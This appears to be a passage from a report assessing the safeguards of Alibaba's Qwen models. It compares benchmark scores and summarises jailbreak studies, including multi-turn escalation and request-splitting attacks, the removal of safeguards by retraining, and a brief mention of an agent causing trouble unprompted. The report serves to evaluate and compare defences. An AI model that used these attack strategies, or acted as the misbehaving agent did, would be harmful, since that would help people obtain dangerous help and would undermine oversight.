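Other Chinese companies have since gone further. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish a system card with independent tests of frontier risks, an 81-page document for its Hy4 model. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. For Alibaba, Thorbecke lists new guardrails on its latest flagship and its decision to keep the more powerful version closed. Neither measure gives outsiders any results to examine. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, so it may have kept Qwen4-Max closed for commercial reasons as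 much as for safety.

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes more about severe risks than any of them, but it is a research institute and does not have Alibaba's commercial pressures. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits it with releasing both a risk management framework and test results in 2025. The tests covered seven areas, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems, and no model crossed a red line. The laboratory's work shows that China has the expertise to run such tests, so Alibaba would not have to look abroad for help.

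Alibaba also has a responsibility that most of its peers lack, because it runs ModelScope, one of the main sites in China for downloading AI models. Tse and colleagues argue that once a model's weights are public, hosting sites are among the few places left where anyone can check users' identities or monitor what happens. Alibaba can decide which Qwen models with safeguards removed are allowed on the site.

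### How much does Chinese safety research count for?

Western readers have some reason to rate Chinese safety work more highly than they usually do. The number of papers published each month has grown quickly on subjects that Western laboratories also take seriously. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, covers loss of control, and Thorbecke points to a Shanghai laboratory that found early ingredients of loss of control in five leading open-weight models. Foreign assessors who work mainly from English documents are also likely to undercount what Chinese companies publish, and Alibaba's 2025 safety report may be an example.

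Company practice looks much weaker. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only about 31 (3.6%) came with a safety report from the developer. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but that compliance was patchy worldwide. Official priorities may partly explain this. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

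The word "safety" can also mislead. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because the Communist Party's political goals remain central to it. This is a good reason for caution about Alibaba's official certificates, since the required tests include political content. The warning applies less to Concordia's paper count, which covers topics such as weapons misuse and power-seeking.

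Evidence about the company itself should count more in judging Alibaba than the national research record. University researchers can download Qwen, find a weakness and publish a way to fix it without Alibaba changing anything. Tencent's system card is a better sign of what a large Chinese company can do under the same laws. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with claims about its safety training but no comparable results.

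## Independent tests of Qwen's safeguards

Several groups tested Qwen models with harmful requests in 2025 and 2026. The results ranged from almost perfect to very poor, depending largely on what the testers asked for and how long they kept trying.

### High marks for refusing

In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute collected Qwen3.6-max-preview's scores on public benchmarks as evidence for the domain in which Alibaba got its C-. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford, the model scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with a score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 0.97, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.96 and Mistral's model got 0.67. Qwen's lead over GPT-5.5 is tiny, with the five component scores averaging 0.978 for Qwen and 0.974 for GPT-5.5.

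A model that refused everything could do well on most refusal tests, but not on XSTest, the HELM component that includes harmless questions that only sound dangerous. Qwen scored 0.97 on XSTest, while Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.46.

AIR-Bench has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Qwen scored 0.86, level with Claude and behind GLM 5.1 (0.94) and GPT-5.5 (0.93). It scored lowest, at 0.78, in the area that includes cybersecurity. On TrustLLM, which also covers matters such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy, Qwen scored 0.60. Only Claude scored higher, at 0.62, but Qwen's second place means little because all eight models scored between 0.50 and 0.62.

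Qwen's 0.98 on HELM is good evidence that it recognises open requests for harmful help, but weak evidence about how it handles more devious ones. One component, HarmBench, originally wrapped harmful requests in 16 attack methods, but HELM puts them to the model directly, according to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford lab that catalogues AI tests. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless describes this component as a test of jailbreak resistance. Another component reuses old conversations between human attackers and a chatbot as a fixed list of prompts, as AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* explains, so nobody adapts the attack to Qwen's answers. A third consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, according to AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*. AIMS marks all three as saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

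### 99.5 on hazardous virology

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a dashboard of six risk tests on which a lower score is better. Qwen3.6-max-preview scored 99.5 on the test about hazardous virology questions.

The Center for AI Safety, which makes the dashboard, describes this test in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* as measuring a model's "usefulness at answering dual-use biology questions", meaning questions whose answers could help both legitimate research and someone planning harm. Lower scores are safer, so Qwen's 99.5 means it answered nearly everything it should have refused. The Future of Life Institute's sheet instead describes the test as measuring how often models refuse such questions, which would make 99.5 an excellent score.

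Most of Qwen's competitors did no better. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models scored 100, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.5, GLM 5.1 98.4 and GPT-5.5 84. Only xAI's Grok 4.3 (43.9) and Claude (42.3) held back more than half the time.

The same model can score 0.98 and 99.5 because the two sets of questions look so different. The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory work that 57 virologists helped to write, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Experts picked out the ones a model should decline. Such a question can read like a scientist asking why an experiment failed, with no mention of a weapon or a victim, so a model that has learned to react to stated bad intentions has no cue to refuse.

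SecureBio, the biosecurity group that worked on the virology test, points out in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that a model which declines whenever it is in doubt will frustrate students, doctors and researchers. But Qwen's score is so close to 100 that Alibaba can hardly have balanced that concern against safety on these questions. Failing to refuse a specialist question also matters more than failing to refuse a blunt request, because someone able to ask a specialist question is better placed to use the answer.

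### The missing agent test

Qwen averaged 56.32 on the dashboard, the fifth best of eight models. Its average covers only five of the six tests because it has no score for agent red-teaming, in which attackers try to make an AI agent leak confidential information or disobey higher-priority instructions. The other seven models' averages include that test, which was one of the worst results for most of them.

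| Model | Agent red-teaming | Published average | Average on the five shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 47.1 | 38.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | None | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 60.2 | 54.1 |
| Mistral Large | 90.9 | 69.3 | 64.9 |

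On the five tests that all eight models took, Qwen drops to seventh, ahead of only Mistral. To keep fifth place on all six tests, it would need an agent score below about 65, and only Claude and GPT-5.5 scored that low. Qwen would average 59.6 and come sixth with GLM 5.1's agent score, or average 62.1 and come seventh with DeepSeek's.

Just over two points separate fifth place from seventh on the shared tests, so the rank means little. The gap in the evidence is more serious because developers increasingly use models as agents that read web pages, open files and run code, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these. Agents can also cause trouble with no attacker present, as Alibaba's ROME agent did.

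Qwen's other scores were mixed. It was overconfident on difficult academic questions (66.3, second worst) but did little gratuitous harm in text-based adventure games (17.2, second best). On MASK, the honesty test that Concordia AI also uses, it scored 38.5, compared with 9.9 for GPT-5.5 and 15.8 for GLM 5.1.

### Cisco: one prompt or a whole conversation

Cisco, the American networking company, reported the largest swing in results for any Qwen model. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-32B and seven other open-weight models in two ways. The researchers first sent each model 1,024 single prompts from Cisco's private collection. About 130 worked on Qwen, an attack success rate of 12.7%.

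They then had another AI model hold conversations with each target, typically of five to ten turns, and adapt to the replies. It pursued 96 harmful aims with five general strategies, such as escalating gradually or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. The attack success rate against Qwen rose to 86.2%, and each of the five strategies worked more than 80% of the time.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
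|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Qwen had the widest gap of the eight models. Someone choosing by the first column alone would have preferred Qwen to Gemma, although Gemma held up far better in conversation. Some of Gemma's apparent resistance may come from failing to follow a long attack rather than refusing it, because the model has only one billion parameters.

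Chang and colleagues blame Alibaba's priorities. They say its technical report did not acknowledge safety or security, and that its training favours helpfulness, which an attacker can exploit by presenting a request as research or fiction. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Meta described precautions against malicious retraining, yet its model did slightly worse than Qwen.

The method also has weaknesses. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both to write the attacks and to judge whether they worked, and they warn of false positives and negatives. They also report 499 conversations across all eight models. Trying 96 aims with five strategies takes 480 conversations for a single model, so the figure may be per model. If 499 is the total, each model's rate is based on about 60 conversations.

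Cisco sells the tool that ran the tests, along with products for protecting AI systems, and the report recommends buying this kind of protection. The report includes no response from Alibaba. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests, but it does not explain why Qwen did worse than GLM or GPT-OSS under the same procedure.

Some closed models have the same weakness. In May 2026, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 closed models from five American companies. Conversational attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The most vulnerable closed model was about as easy to manipulate this way as Qwen3-32B.

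### Thirty attacks on every request

An academic group led from Fudan University in Shanghai, which did not share Cisco's commercial motive, found a similar contrast. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. Given the requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the model answered safely 96.7% of the time, which tied it with GPT-5.2 for first place.

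They then tried 30 published jailbreak methods on each of 100 harmful requests. Some methods disguised the wording or presented the request as a programming task, and others used a longer conversation. At least one method worked against Qwen3-VL on every request. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 methods on six requests, Grok 4.1 Fast on four, Gemini 3 Pro on two and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 on none. With only 100 requests, the difference between zero and two could easily be due to chance.

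The models differ more in their share of safe responses across all the attacks, which was 33.4% for Qwen3-VL and 31.4% for Doubao, compared with 41.2% for Gemini, 46.4% for Grok and 54.3% for GPT-5.2.

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's own classifier, to classify those responses, and some of its labels look odd. It labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have labelled at least a quarter as refusals that were also unsafe. A model can begin by refusing and then give harmful detail, but a quarter seems high for that. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

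One part of the study also put Qwen at a disadvantage. To save money, the researchers used a Qwen model to discard the easy questions from three benchmarks, which probably left questions that are hard for Qwen models in particular. Qwen3-VL got 45% on one of these benchmarks, a social bias test called BBQ, while Qwen3.6-max-preview got 94% on HELM's version. The researchers did not filter StrongREJECT or the jailbreak tests this way.

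Qwen3-VL did much better when the attacks involved images, giving safe responses 78.9% of the time, second to GPT-5.2's 97.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that it follows explicit rules well but struggles to recognise the same harm when it is disguised, which would also explain the virology score.

### A near-perfect jailbreak score

A newer and much larger study suggests the opposite. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first for jailbreak resistance, scoring 99.5 out of 100, meaning about one attack in 200 succeeded. Four other Qwen3.5 models, with 4 to 122 billion parameters, scored above 98.

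Some of the models compared with Qwen were weaker than their names in the study suggest. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini (90.2), "Claude-4.5" is the small Haiku model (98.5) and "Gemini 3" is the Flash version (70.3). The Qwen result is still striking because the researchers ran the open models on their own machines, without any filter that Alibaba may put around its hosted service, so the resistance came from the model itself.

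Alibaba may have improved its safety training between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. It may also have trained the newer models against these particular attacks, which researchers had described publicly by 2024. Deniz and colleagues sent each prompt once. They found that, across all the models, resistance to one style of jailbreak barely predicted resistance to another. Running Cisco's conversations on Qwen3.5-27B would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

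The model's other results give some reason for doubt. It scored 85.6 on the study's ordinary safety tests, below GPT-5 mini (95.6) and Haiku (97.0). It did almost perfectly on several of these tests but noticeably worse on two for toxic and otherwise objectionable text. Its privacy score of 48.4 was the lowest of any open-weight model tested. The privacy tests include checks of whether a model will reproduce personal details from old emails and court records.

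### Why the results differ

A low attack success rate can mislead because real attackers try again. Single prompts succeeded against Qwen3-32B 12.7% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, ten at that rate would succeed at least once 74% of the time. At the 0.5% rate that Deniz and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-27B, the figure would be 5%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests however often someone asks, so 74% is probably too high. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than independent attempts would, as Cisco's conversations suggest.

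Most of these tests treat Qwen as a chatbot, but a Chinese think tank tested whether coding models from Alibaba and two competitors could be misused to write attack code. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. These figures pool the three companies' 15 models, of which the think tank rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk.

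A model can refuse a request in one language and answer it in another. Under one attack in Ma and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Qwen3-VL came third of five on the study's main multilingual test, but that test measured how well models judge whether text in 18 languages is safe, not whether they refuse to write unsafe text.

A company that hosts a model can screen its inputs and outputs, and these filters can greatly improve security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the American nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. It did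 not test Qwen, so it offers no comparable estimate for the external filters Alibaba says it uses.

Government testers could fill some of these gaps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has assessed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and compared the model with others from the United States and China.

### Taking the safeguards off

All the Qwen results above, including the 99.5 for Qwen3.5-27B, apply only to the models as Alibaba released them. The Future of Life Institute found "no tamper-resistant safeguards" in the open Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models, meaning nothing designed to stop someone from training the refusals away.

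None of the studies above tested a Qwen model after someone had deliberately removed its safeguards. Deniz and colleagues did test one that had been retrained for an innocent purpose. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate its R1 reasoning model, a process called distillation. The retrained version scored 7.9 out of 100 on language tasks with slightly altered wording, far below the original. It scored 46.3 on jailbreak resistance.

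The researchers blame the lack of a training step in which the model practises on its own answers as well as copying R1's. When the developers of another model family, Cogito, retrained the same Qwen model with that step included, it handled altered wording better than the original. The test of altered wording measures reliability, not refusal, so it does not show how quickly safety training wears off, but it does show that retraining can change a Qwen model drastically even without harmful intent. The scores of Alibaba's own releases are therefore a poor guide to how the many models others have built on Qwen will behave.
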